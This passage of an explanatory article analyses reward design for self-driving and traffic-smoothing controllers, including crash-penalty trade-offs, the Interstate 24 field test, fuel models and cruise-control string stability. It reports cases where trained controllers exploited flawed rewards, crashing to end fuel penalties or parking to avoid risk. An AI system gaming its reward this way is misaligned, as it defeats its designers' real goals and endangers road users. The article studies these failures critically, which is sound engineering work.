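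The junction reward, by Isele and colleagues (2018), requires about five completed drives per crash. Each drive is only about 20 m long, so this is one crash every 110 m. The reward for driving among pedestrians, from a system called LeTS-Drive (Cai and colleagues, 2019), is the most cautious of the nine. It requires 25 completed drives of 40 m per crash, or one crash per kilometre. (The study prints this reward's crash return as −516, which leaves out the car's speed. The value of −2,342 in the table includes it and matches the study's final result.)

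Knox and colleagues compared these distances with American drivers' crash records. They took the rate of police-reported crashes among 16- and 17-year-olds, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for legally drunk drivers of that age. None of the nine rewards requires a crash rate lower than this estimate. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a controller could crash about 2,000 times as often as the estimate before staying parked would score higher than driving.

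The comparison is rough because the human rates cover all kinds of roads, while the two distances come from a junction and from crowded streets, where a car meets far more hazards per kilometre. Human drivers also have minor collisions that are never reported to the police. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

The same reward values also affect choices during a drive, so they matter even if a passenger or a dispatcher decides whether the car leaves its parking space. The junction reward subtracts 0.05 points for each second of waiting, and a crash loses about 11 points, counting the lost reward for reaching the other side. Ignoring discounting, a controller would score higher on average by going one second earlier as long as this raised the chance of a crash by less than 0.45 percentage points. To save five seconds, it could accept an extra risk of about one crash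 in 44 crossings.

The time limit also affects the result. With the 60-second limit that Isele and colleagues used at junctions with a blocked view, a parked car would lose 3 points instead of 1. If the other returns stayed the same, about two completed drives per crash would be enough for driving to score better than staying parked. A delay penalty that looks small can therefore cancel much of the penalty for crashing.

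### Why not raise the penalty?

In the worked example, the return for a crash would have to drop from −50 to about −200,000 to require no more than one crash per 2,000 km, roughly the rate implied for the drunk teenager. The usual objection is that a controller trained with such a penalty would learn not to move.

The objection has some merit. A controller that already completes 99 per cent of its drives would earn an average of about −1,900 points per drive under this reward, so it would score higher by staying parked, and then it would get no more practice. Early in training, when nearly every drive ends in a crash, even a mild penalty can have this effect, which is why CaRL's penalty is so small.

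Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for learning depends on how well the controller currently drives, whereas the cost of a real crash does not. They propose fixing the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on the road, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it as the controller improves. In the worked example, driving has a higher expected return than parking as long as the crash return is above

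$$-100 \times \frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the share of drives that the controller currently completes. At 90 per cent the limit is −900, at 99 per cent it is −9,900, and at 99.95 per cent it is −199,900. A schedule that stays within these limits would never make parking the better choice, and by the end the controller would be training on the true reward.

They also suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, but they don't test either remedy. Starting this way is more practical now than when they wrote, since many developers begin with imitation learning. A very large penalty for a very rare event is also hard to learn from, because one batch of training drives may contain no crashes and the next may contain one that outweighs everything else.

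Reward shaping, like a high collision penalty, can keep a controller from moving. When Jaeger and colleagues trained with Roach's reward and large batches, the controller got stuck standing still on many routes. The shaping terms gave a stationary car high reward for its position and direction, and it lost only the reward for speed. A lower collision penalty would not have fixed this. By the end of training, the controller had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

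Designers still need a way to choose the true penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would remove the need for arbitrary weights. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life saved. If a completed 10 km trip were worth $20 and the only cost were the risk of killing someone, driving would break even at one death per 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million km. The method makes the assumed trade-off explicit, but it does not settle how much risk society should accept.

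### The same test on newer rewards

CaRL's 2025 reward fails the ordering check because a car that completes half the route without breaking any soft rules and then crashes scores 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car scores zero. On a one-kilometre route, ten metres of progress offsets the collision penalty.

This design deters crashes mainly through the loss of later rewards. A car that crashes at the start of a route loses up to 101 points, 100 of which are rewards it can no longer earn. It loses up to 51 points if it crashes halfway, and at most 6 with 5 per cent of the route left. The incentive to avoid crashes is therefore strong in general but weakens as the car nears its destination. The version for nuPlan, which gives 60 of the 100 points for time without a crash, narrowly passes the ordering check, because a parked car would earn about 60 points and one that crashed halfway about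 50.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward simple enough to test in full. A car receives 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision and each departure from the road. The drive continues after a collision, so a car that hits something once and then reaches its goal earns 0.25 points. A parked car earns zero, so the reward fails the ordering check. If a collision ended the drive, the indifference point would be a success rate of 0.75/1.75, or 43 per cent, and driving would still beat parking even if 57 per cent of drives ended in a crash.

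Yet the trained controllers drove far better than this. In 10,000 new scenes of nine seconds each, an average of 0.44 per cent of the cars in a scene collided, and 99.8 per cent reached their goals. A car that reaches its goal without a collision earns 1 point instead of 0.25, so the controller scores higher by finding a safe way through whenever one exists. The indifference point describes only what happens when safety and progress conflict, so it does not predict the crash rate in other situations.

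The collision penalty is much larger in *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A car that collides loses 3.5 points and is removed from the simulation, while one that reaches the goal earns 0.5. On these terms alone, the expected reward is zero when 3.5/4 of drives are completed, or seven completed drives per crash. If each drive covers 100 m, this is one crash every 750 m, slightly less cautious than LeTS-Drive in 2019. The simulator's other shaping terms could move this result in either direction.

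When a reward is given for each waypoint passed, the crash risk it accepts depends on the length of the drive. In the reward that Sisask and colleagues used, even with the highest collision weight, a car that crashes at 10 m/s scores higher than a parked car if it passes more than eight waypoints first.

Other rewards cannot be tested from their published descriptions. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru, 2026) gives a collision penalty of 50 points and formulas for five other terms, but refers readers to an earlier paper for the six weights. If all the weights were 1 and the controller acted ten times a second, five seconds at the ideal following distance would offset the penalty, but other weights could give a very different time.

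### What later reviews found

In their 2024 review of a partly different set of publications, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most still added up their reward terms without explicit weights. They object that a plain sum gives safety no priority over progress, but a designer can build that priority into the terms themselves. For example, LeTS-Drive's reward is an unweighted sum, yet it was the most cautious that Knox and colleagues tested, because its collision penalty starts at 500 points and grows with the square of the speed.

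The review found no general method for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks, which it criticises as hard to apply by hand. Two imagined drives are easy to compare, but nobody can list every situation in which a reward might encourage bad driving. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore call for automatic validation and suggest starting with software that generates dangerous traffic situations.

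*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists many of the same kinds of terms, including rewards for heading alignment and penalties for abrupt steering. It also lists small bonuses for every step without a collision. A parked car collects such a bonus for the whole drive, which helps the reward pass the ordering check but can also teach a controller to keep the car still.

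## Why can saving fuel make a controller less safe?

When Jang and colleagues first trained a cruise controller to save fuel, it learned to crash, because a crash ended the simulated drive and stopped the penalties for burning fuel. They had solved this problem by November 2022, when the final version controlled the speed of 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Human drivers who want to save fuel usually look further ahead, leave a larger gap and brake less, all of which makes a crash less likely.

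Those crashes came from how fuel savings were calculated in the reward and had little to do with the physics of saving fuel. Other risks are harder to remove by changing the reward formula, because very large gaps and unusually low speeds change how surrounding drivers behave.

### How one car can absorb a traffic wave

The project targeted the stop-and-go wave, a stretch of slow traffic that moves backwards along a busy road. One driver slows a little, the next reacts late and slows a little more, until somebody further back has to stop. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed of these waves at 10 to 20 km/h and describes some that travelled 50 km. Every car that meets the wave brakes, crawls and accelerates again, which wastes fuel and raises the risk of a crash.

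Traffic waves can form without any obstacle. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a test in which about 20 people drove around a ring road, told only to keep a safe distance. After around 90 seconds, a stable wave was circulating. When one car switched to automatic speed control, the wave soon died out, but it returned when a human took over again.

In the original experiment, reported in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), one controlled car reduced the variance of speeds by 50 to 80 per cent and fuel use by 20 to 40 per cent, according to Jang and colleagues. Because the control was switched on and off in the same traffic, this is good evidence that it caused the reductions. But Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues point out in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) that real motorways are different, since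 the ring-road cars stayed below 30 mph and met about ten times as many waves per mile as motorway drivers usually do.

A car absorbs a wave by slowing down early. Suppose the car ahead drives at 20 m/s for 50 seconds, then at 10 m/s for 10 seconds as it passes through a wave, covering 1,100 m in that minute. A follower that copies it has to brake and accelerate again, but one that drives at a steady 18.3 m/s covers the same distance in the same time. The steady follower needs up to 83 m of extra gap, which opens before the slowdown and closes during it. The cars behind it have a steady leader to follow, so the wave doesn't travel further back in that lane.

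Slowing early can also backfire. In a 2010 trial on a Dutch motorway, operators lowered speed limits to dissolve approaching traffic waves, but the lower limits sometimes set off new ones, according to the review by He and colleagues.

### What a fuel model counts

Researchers cannot put a fuel meter in every car on a motorway, so they estimate fuel use from each car's motion. MOVES, the official US emissions model, starts with the engine power a car needs per tonne. For a passenger car, this is approximately

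$$P = \frac{Av + Bv^2 + Cv^3}{m} + v\,(a + g\sin\theta)$$

where $v$ is speed, $a$ acceleration, $m$ the car's mass, $g$ gravity and $\theta$ the slope of the road. The constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ describe resistance from the tyres, the moving parts and the air. MOVES then looks up the emission rate for that combination of speed and power.

With Ji and colleagues' values for a passenger car, holding 15 m/s on a level road takes 3 kW per tonne. Accelerating at 1 m/s² at the same speed takes 18 kW per tonne, and a petrol car loses the energy as heat when it brakes afterwards. A smooth drive therefore uses less fuel than a stop-and-go one with the same average speed.

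The Nashville project built its own, simpler model. Carpio, Almatrudi and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data*, give its main formula for fuel burned per second:

$$f = C(v) + P(v)\,a + Q(v)\,a_+^2 + Z(v)\,\theta$$

Here $C$, $P$, $Q$ and $Z$ are functions fitted to data, and $a_+$ is the acceleration when it is positive and zero otherwise, so hard acceleration uses disproportionately more fuel. The model also sets a minimum fuel use for idling, and sets fuel use to zero when a moving car slows sharply enough for the engine to cut its fuel supply. The team compared the model with a real Toyota RAV4 driven on rollers, and concluded that the model's estimates can be reliable if engineers first calibrate the detailed simulation behind it to the specific car.

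The fuel model affects how a controller learns to drive. This formula does not include the gap to the car ahead, so a controller gains nothing by following a lorry closely to reduce air resistance. In a realistic model, fuel use jumps when the gearbox shifts, and Jang and colleagues show that continually varying the speed around a shift point can then use the least fuel. The project smoothed out these jumps so that a constant speed would use the least fuel.

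### Why crashing and stopping can pay

The first version of the reward had only two terms:

$$r = -c_0 E - c_1 a^2$$

$E$ is the fuel the car burned during the time step, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are weights. Neither term can be positive, so each further step can only lower the return.

Suppose a car loses 1 point per gram of fuel, and burns 1.5 grams a second at motorway speed and 0.3 when idling. Over a 50-second drive, a car that stays at motorway speed loses 75 points, and one that stands still loses 15. A car that crashes at motorway speed after five seconds loses only 7.5, because the drive ends there. Crashing therefore gives the highest return and normal driving the lowest. The squared acceleration term adds to the problem by penalising the hard braking that would prevent a crash.

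The second version added a bonus of 1 point for every step and a penalty whenever the gap was too small or too large. In the example, a bonus of more than 1.5 points a second would make driving on better than crashing. But no per-step bonus can make driving better than standing still, because a stationary car also receives it and burns less fuel.

The cars in Jang and colleagues' simulator kept crashing and leaving very large gaps, and most of the controllers worsened fuel economy. The bonus may have been too small to outweigh the penalties, but the team does not give the weights for this version.

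Stopping saves fuel only if fuel use is measured over a fixed period. Over a fixed distance, the car has to finish the trip, so using the least fuel means getting the most miles per gallon. Jang and colleagues describe their reward as covering a fixed length of road. But *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, describes a closely related controller for which each training drive lasts a fixed 50 seconds. Both publications describe stopping as a solution that the designers had to rule out.

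### Five versions of the reward

| Version | Main change | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and for acceleration | Crashes and very large gaps |
| 2 | A bonus for every step, and a penalty for gaps outside a set range | Crashes and very large gaps, and usually worse fuel economy |
| 3 | Counts the fuel of 24 cars behind as well, over a longer horizon, with the leader's recent speeds as an input | No crashes or stopping, but always the largest gap allowed; miles per gallon up 20% across all cars |
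| 4 | A small penalty for larger gaps, and a recommended speed as an input | Reasonable gaps; miles per gallon up 23% |
| 5, used on the road | Adjusts the car's own cruise control, with a penalty for straying from the recommended speed | Reasonable gaps; miles per gallon up 23% |

The crashes ended with version 3, but Jang and colleagues made several changes at once and do not report testing them separately. They changed the fuel term and the horizon, and they let the controller observe the leader's recent speeds, which may have helped it anticipate braking. Counting the fuel of the cars behind encourages smooth driving, because when the controlled car brakes hard, 24 others have to brake and accelerate too. It does not obviously discourage stopping, since a stationary queue burns less fuel per second than a moving one. A longer horizon discourages crashing if ordinary driving earns a positive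 reward, because the controller then loses more future reward when it crashes.

The incentive to fall behind also seems to have remained. A separate rule made the car accelerate whenever the gap exceeded 120 m or six seconds, whichever was longer, and the version 3 controller stayed right at this limit. The rule probably did more than the reward to keep the car from stopping.

Version 4 therefore penalised larger gaps. Lichtlé and colleagues publish the weights for a very similar reward:

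$$r = -0.06\,\bar{E} - 0.02\,a^2 - 0.6\,I - 0.005\,\frac{s}{v}$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average fuel use of the controlled car and the 24 behind it, $s/v$ is the time gap, and $I$ is 1 if the gap is outside the permitted range and 0 otherwise. (The last term applies only when the gap is above 10 m and the car is moving.) Braking at 3 m/s², the limit in this simulator, loses 0.18 points. Getting so close that the safety rule takes over loses 0.6, so the controller has good reason to brake earlier. Lengthening the gap from two seconds to six loses only 0.02, the same as braking at 1 m/s². With these weights, leaving a long gap is usually better than braking repeatedly.

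The version used on the road sets the target speed of the car's built-in adaptive cruise control and selects one of three following distances, of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds, rather than choosing an acceleration. It does not observe the distance to the car ahead, which only the built-in system uses. This gave the team less precise control, but let them equip nearly 100 cars instead of a few and left the manufacturer's own safety functions in place.

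None of the five rewards contains a term for collisions. Collision avoidance depended only on the penalty for gaps outside the permitted range and on fixed rules outside the neural network.

### The failsafe

In simulation, the main rule was a failsafe that overrode the network and braked at 3 m/s² when the car came too close to its leader. Ordinary time to collision (TTC) misses a dangerously short gap between cars at equal speeds, so Jang and colleagues exaggerate the speed of the controlled car:

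$$\text{inflated closing speed} = v\left(1 + \tfrac{4}{30}\right) + 1 - v_{\text{lead}}$$

The failsafe brakes when the gap is less than six seconds at this closing speed. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, the inflated closing speed is 34 + 1 − 30 = 5 m/s, so the minimum gap is 30 m, or one second. Writing $c$ for the true closing speed, the rule simplifies to

$$s_{\min} = 6c + 0.8v + 6$$

When both cars travel at 10 m/s, the minimum gap is 14 m, or 1.4 seconds. When the following car travels at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 25 m/s, the minimum is 60 m.

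The ring-road experiments used a simpler rule called FollowerStopper. With its standard settings, it treats any gap above 6 m as safe when the car and the one ahead are moving at the same speed, however fast that is. A car takes nearly a second to cover 6 m at 7 m/s, but only a fifth of a second at 30 m/s.

The failsafe alone does not prevent every crash. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with the minimum gap of 30 m, and the leader brakes at 6 m/s². If the failsafe responds a tenth of a second later by braking at 3 m/s², the cars collide after about 4.4 seconds, with a closing speed of 13 m/s. The controlled car would have needed a gap of about 78 m to stop in time. Jang and colleagues describe this failsafe as an aid to training and note that the real cars had many other failsafes.

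### Larger gaps and the drivers around them

A controller that saves fuel by leaving a gap of 80 m or more at this speed would also be safer, because it would avoid that crash. In Jang and colleagues' simulations, the learned controller left larger gaps than cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, which mostly stayed close to the failsafe's minimum gap.

Tests with real cars have had similar results. In *Energy and flow effects of optimal automated driving in mixed traffic*, Ard, Guo and colleagues drove automated cars on a track among virtual traffic. They report that anticipating the car ahead saved energy without reducing safety or traffic flow. People can also learn to drive this way. In *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025), drivers who took a course kept larger gaps on a closed circuit afterwards and used less fuel by the researchers' estimate,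 with no significant change in average speed.

On a busy motorway, however, a long gap encourages other drivers to cut in, and impatient drivers behind may follow too closely. Ji and colleagues note that both happened in earlier field experiments. A car that cuts in leaves only a short gap, and when the car behind is too close, even moderate braking can cause a rear-end collision.

Lichtlé and colleagues tested their controller with and without cut-ins, using a lane-changing model based on data from Interstate 24. With 4 per cent of the cars using the controller, cut-ins reduced the improvement in miles per gallon from 17 to 8 per cent on one recorded drive, and from 20 to 15 per cent on another. On the two drives with the least to gain, the improvement was slightly larger with cut-ins. The tests did not measure the danger of cut-ins, because the simulator placed each car that cut in at a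 safe distance.

A controller does not need a huge gap to save most of the fuel. Ji and colleagues used roadside cameras on Interstate 24 to reconstruct more than 500,000 drives through congested traffic. For each one, they calculated a smoother drive with the same start, finish and duration. The smoothed car could never be ahead of the original one, nor more than a distance $\delta$ behind it:

$$x_{\text{original}}(t) - \delta \;\le\; x_{\text{smooth}}(t) \;\le\; x_{\text{original}}(t)$$

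With the gap limit $\delta$ set at only 32 m, smoothing cut estimated carbon dioxide emissions by 6 to 11 per cent, depending on the lane. At 161 m, the reduction was 9.8 to 14.1 per cent. In one example, doubling that limit increased the saving only from 11.3 to 13.9 per cent. Designers can therefore cap the gap well below the length that saves the most fuel and lose relatively little of the saving.

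With the 161 m limit, the estimated saving was 26 to 32 per cent for heavy lorries and about 11 per cent for passenger cars.

### Slow cars on a fast road

The simplest way to save fuel on an open motorway is to drive more slowly. Jang and colleagues trained one controller for low speeds and another for high speeds, then tested them with 4 per cent of the cars under control. The table shows the fuel saved per mile across all cars and the change in their average speed, in per cent, under one of the project's two speed planners. (A speed planner is a central program that recommends speeds based on traffic data from further down the road.)

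| Simulated traffic | Low-speed controller: fuel saved | Speed | High-speed controller: fuel saved | Speed | Combination used on the road: fuel saved | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, average 12 mph | 6.7 | +8.7 | 0.9 | +3.2 | 2.9 | +9.2 |
| Traffic wave, average 40 mph | 18.5 | −1.7 | −1.4 | +0.1 | 17.5 | −2.1 |
| Free traffic, average 72 mph | 25.1 | −27.5 | 0.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

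The low-speed controller works well in congestion, where it saves fuel with little or no loss of speed. In free traffic, where there were hardly any waves to remove, it slowed the traffic from 72 to 52 mph. By the MOVES formula, a car needs about 35 per cent less energy per mile at 52 mph than at 72, which is more than enough to explain why the controller appears to save even more fuel there than in congestion. With the other speed planner, the average fell to 47 mph.

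A car doing 52 mph where others do 72 is a hazard, because a driver who notices it from 50 m behind is closing at 8.8 m/s and has less than six seconds to brake or change lanes. The simulation could not measure this risk because it had only one lane, and the cars behind reliably adjusted their speed.

The team therefore used the low-speed controller below 60 mph and the high-speed one above it. This solved the problem in the free-traffic test but eliminated the entire fuel saving. The combined controller's results in that test are identical to the high-speed controller's, so the cars probably never dropped below 60 mph. The test does not show how quickly a car would speed up again if it slowed to 50 mph on an otherwise clear road and the low-speed controller took over.

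### The week on Interstate 24

The test ran during the morning rush hour from 14 to 18 November 2022. The schedule Jang and colleagues describe was far from a controlled experiment. On Monday, more than 80 Nissans used their ordinary cruise control, while five used the learned controller. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. More than 80 cars used the learned controller on Wednesday and Thursday, and 100 used it on Friday.

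The controlled cars made up roughly 2 per cent or more of local traffic, according to *CIRCLES*, the project's final report to the US Department of Energy. Most of the simulations had assumed 4 per cent.

Several faults appeared that had not shown up in the simulator. On Monday, the cruise control responded late to commands, and its speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car was at a standstill. The next day, the team added new limits on the speed setting. The final limits kept it between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average speed, and never below 20 or above 73 mph. The server that recommended speeds failed for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday.

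The team measured the effect with 276 roadside cameras, which recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. They grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest controlled car. Vehicles close behind a controlled car had less variable speeds and lower estimated fuel use than those further back.

In one comparison, Jang and colleagues used Friday's data for vehicles below 23 m/s to measure how widely speed and acceleration were scattered. The determinant of the covariance matrix was 10.2 within 300 m of a controlled car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 m. The area of the scatter is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16 per cent smaller close behind the controlled cars.

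This pattern fits the theory, but it is weak evidence of how much fuel the test saved. Nobody knows how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars, and the researchers considered the days too different to compare directly. Traffic near a controlled car may also have differed from the rest for other reasons, such as higher density.

Vehicles close behind a controlled car were also slower on average, which may account for some of the apparent saving. Jang and colleagues report fuel use per unit of time, which is usually lower at lower speeds even if a car uses just as much fuel per mile.

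There is even less evidence on safety. Jang and colleagues tested the controllers extensively in simulation and on practice drives, but left most of the details to later papers. Their results from the test week include no figures for crashes, near misses or time to collision.

Even a test with no crashes would have been weak evidence of safety. If all 100 cars had averaged 50 km/h for three hours on each of three mornings, they would have covered 45,000 km. The 95 per cent upper bound on the crash rate would then still be one crash every 15,000 km, while American drivers average about one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. The test cars also had human drivers ready to intervene.

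### How large were the savings?

Published figures for traffic smoothing vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Setting | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-road experiments, 2017 | One controlled car at low speed | 20 to 40% less fuel |
| Lichtlé and colleagues, 2023 | Simulation with 4% of cars controlled | 4 to 20% more miles per gallon |
| Jang and colleagues, 2024 | Simulation of one congested drive with 4% controlled | 9% more miles per gallon |
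| Berkeley team's summary, 2025 | Traffic near the controlled cars on Interstate 24 | 15 to 20% less energy |
| Ji and colleagues, 2026 | Calculated potential on Interstate 24, with a 161 m gap limit | 9.8 to 14.1% less carbon dioxide |

The figure of 15 to 20 per cent comes from a 2025 post on the Berkeley AI Research blog, *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing*. The 2024 preprint has no overall percentage for the road test. Ji and colleagues cite the 2025 journal version by Jang and colleagues for a field reduction of 12 to 16 per cent.

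Different units may explain part of the difference. If a car uses a fraction $s$ less fuel per mile, its miles per gallon rise by $s/(1-s)$, so 12 to 16 per cent less fuel equals 14 to 19 per cent more miles per gallon. Both field estimates also depend on comparing traffic near the controlled cars with traffic further away, so they share the problems described above and do not mean that the whole motorway used 15 per cent less fuel that week.

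The later figures from Ji and colleagues come from a proper comparison, because each smoothed drive covers the same distance in the same time as the original. But they are calculations of the savings possible with full knowledge of the traffic ahead. The possible saving varied from day to day, from 2.5 per cent during severe congestion after a crash or similar incident to about 17 per cent on days with milder waves. The calculations cover one car at a time, and several cars smoothing together might save more.

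### Traffic lights

Cars can save fuel in towns by avoiding unnecessary stops, which is often called eco-driving. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 200 m from a light that will turn green in 20 seconds. If it slows to 10 m/s, it arrives as the light changes and does not have to stop.

Measuring fuel savings requires care. *Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022) tested a real car on a track with simulated lights and traffic. The researchers ran each experiment in both directions because slope and weather alone changed fuel economy by 2 to 3 per cent.

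In the largest study, *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (2024), Jayawardana and colleagues at MIT used reinforcement learning to control simulated cars at 6,011 intersections with traffic lights in Atlanta, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They estimate that carbon emissions at intersections would fall by 11 to 22 per cent if every car drove this way. Indirect measures such as TTC showed no overall loss of safety compared with human driving. This is encouraging, but real drivers may be less patient than simulated ones behind a car that slows down long before a light.

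Rewarding fuel savings can also encourage a controller to drive through a light that is about to turn red. A 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 m/s loses about 170 kJ of kinetic energy when it stops. If its engine turns a quarter of the fuel's energy into motion, getting back up to speed takes about 16 grams of petrol, worth roughly two US cents. At the US government's 2020 figure of $11.6 million per life saved, avoiding the stop would be worthwhile only if the added risk of killing someone was below about 1 in 580 million, even before counting injuries and damage. A reward that valued both fuel and crashes in dollars this way would almost never favour running the light.

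## Why can moving traffic faster conflict with safety?

A lane carries more traffic when cars drive closer together, but a car that follows closely has less time to react. Efficiency here means traffic flow, the number of vehicles that pass a point each hour, and travel time. If each car passes $h$ seconds after the one ahead, the flow per lane is

$$q = \frac{3600}{h}$$

Shortening the headway from 2.0 to 1.3 seconds raises a road's flow from 1,800 vehicles an hour to about 2,770, an increase of 54 per cent.

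At 30 m/s, those headways leave gaps of 55.5 m and 34.5 m between cars 4.5 m long. If the leader brakes and the follower takes one second to respond, the follower covers 30 m before it slows. That uses up just over half of the longer gap and nearly all of the shorter one. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the follower covers 45 m, so at the shorter headway it hits the leader if both cars brake equally hard to a stop.

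In light traffic, short headways add risk and save practically no time, since the driver who follows closely arrives only 0.7 seconds earlier. They save more time when a road is full. If 2,000 cars an hour arrive at a lane that carries 1,800, the queue grows by 200 cars an hour, and a driver who joins it after an hour waits nearly seven minutes.

### String stability

A headway that is safe for two cars can be unsafe in a column of thirty. A column is string stable if a change of speed shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) distinguishes string stability from local stability, which requires only that one car settles back to its proper distance behind a leader moving at a steady speed.

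One of their examples is a controller that matches its speed $v$ to the gap $s$:

$$a = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{s}{T} - v\right)$$

Here $T$ is the desired time gap, and $\tau$ is roughly how long the car takes to correct its speed. A single follower is locally stable for any positive $T$ and $\tau$, but a column is string stable only if $T \ge 2\tau$. A car that takes one second to correct its speed therefore needs a time gap of at least two seconds.

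With a shorter gap, disturbances of some frequencies grow. For the worst frequency, each car multiplies the speed change of the one ahead by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\left(1-\frac{T}{2\tau}\right)^2}}$$

For $T$ = 1.3 and $\tau$ = 1, the variation in speed grows by a factor of only 1.07 from one car to the next, which nobody in the first few cars would notice. But if the leader's speed rises and falls by 1 m/s every 12 seconds, the tenth follower's varies by 1.9 m/s and the thirtieth's by 7.1 m/s. The leader never brakes harder than about 0.5 m/s², but the thirtieth follower has to brake at 3.7 m/s², which is more than the 3 m/s² available to the car-following controller that Zhu and colleagues trained.

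String stability does not rule out collisions either. Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026), in *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*, point out that a column may damp small disturbances and still crash in hard braking, because brakes have limited force. Their controller adds a safety distance of approximately

$$\frac{v^2 - v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b}$$

whenever a car is faster than its leader, where $b$ is the braking that every car can guarantee even on the steepest slope. With $b$ = 6 m/s², a car doing 30 m/s behind one doing 20 m/s needs an extra 42 m. At equal speeds the term is zero, so it takes up no road space in steady traffic.

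They prove that the cars never collide, and that each car's speed stays within the range of speeds of the car ahead, plus or minus a fixed amount. To obtain this proof, they gave up their earlier controller's guarantee about flow, which was that every gap would stay below a set maximum. A car with limited engine power cannot always keep up with the car ahead.

### Measurements on commercial cruise control

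Adaptive cruise control (ACC) does the same job as the learned car-following controllers, and researchers have tested it much more on real cars. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) collected more than 1,200 miles of data from seven 2018-model cars. The models they fitted to the data were string unstable for all seven cars, at both the shortest and the longest following distance.

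The team then put seven identical cars, set to the shortest following distance, behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car slowed more than the one ahead. By the last car, the 6 mph slowdown had grown to 25 mph, and the ACC switched off because the car had dropped below the system's minimum operating speed. In simulations of longer columns, some cars collided, but the simulations did not include the automatic emergency braking that real cars have.

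The systems' slow responses help explain this. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds in five cars, longer than the cars' shortest headway setting of just over one second. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute slow responses to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride.

Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) ran what is probably the most informative test of traffic flow, reported in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*. They drove ten cars of different models in a line on a Hungarian test track, behind a robotic car that braked at 3 m/s² and then sped up again. The middle column of the table gives typical results on a flat surface. The last column covers runs in which the lead car slowed from 40 to 20 km/h.

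| Time-gap setting | Size of the slowdown, from second car to last | Flow lost while speeding up again (vehicles an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | More than doubled | 407 |
| Medium | Roughly unchanged | 106 |
| Long | Nearly halved | 4 |

Before somebody braked hard, the short-gap column had the highest flow, around 2,000 vehicles an hour. Afterwards, its flow was about the same as the medium-gap column's, although it kept its advantage after small slowdowns. The long-gap column was the most stable but consistently had the lowest flow.

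On a second track with hills and bends, the columns were unstable at every setting. In one short-gap run, the first car slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h, although nobody had braked on purpose. All these tests took place at 60 km/h or less, so they provide little evidence about motorway speeds.

Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2019 test on public roads in which seven cars with ACC drove almost 500 km together. Columns of more than three or four cars became so unstable that they risked collisions. But human drivers also amplify disturbances, and Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial ACC might still do better than people.

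### Learned controllers in mixed traffic

In March 2026, Kumar and colleagues published simulations of what happens to a road's capacity as learned controllers replace human drivers. Their reward adds terms for time to collision (TTC), following distance, jerk, speeding and fuel. The following-distance term looks complicated in print but simplifies to

$$f = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{s}{s^*}\right]^2\right), \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT$$

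where $s^*$ is the desired gap. The term is 1 at the desired gap and 0.79 at either half or double that gap, so it treats following far too closely the same as leaving too much room. The TTC term does not correct this in steady traffic, because TTC is then infinite.

In the simulation, 100 cars followed a leader in a single lane, and the leader's speed varied between 0 and 90 km/h. Cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) represented human drivers, and the desired time gap was 1.5 seconds. Replacing all the IDM drivers with learned controllers raised capacity from 1,596 to 1,716 vehicles an hour, or 7.5 per cent. Replacing half raised it by only 1.1 per cent, and 70 per cent of the total gain came from replacing the last quarter.

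The choice of time gap had a larger effect than automation. In traffic made up entirely of learned controllers, capacity was 1,773 vehicles an hour when 60 per cent of cars had a one-second gap, and 1,508 when 60 per cent had a two-second gap. The average time gap differs by 0.4 seconds between these two mixtures, and the average headway at capacity differs by 0.36 seconds. The headway formula therefore predicts nearly all of the difference in capacity, which does not reflect more skilful driving.

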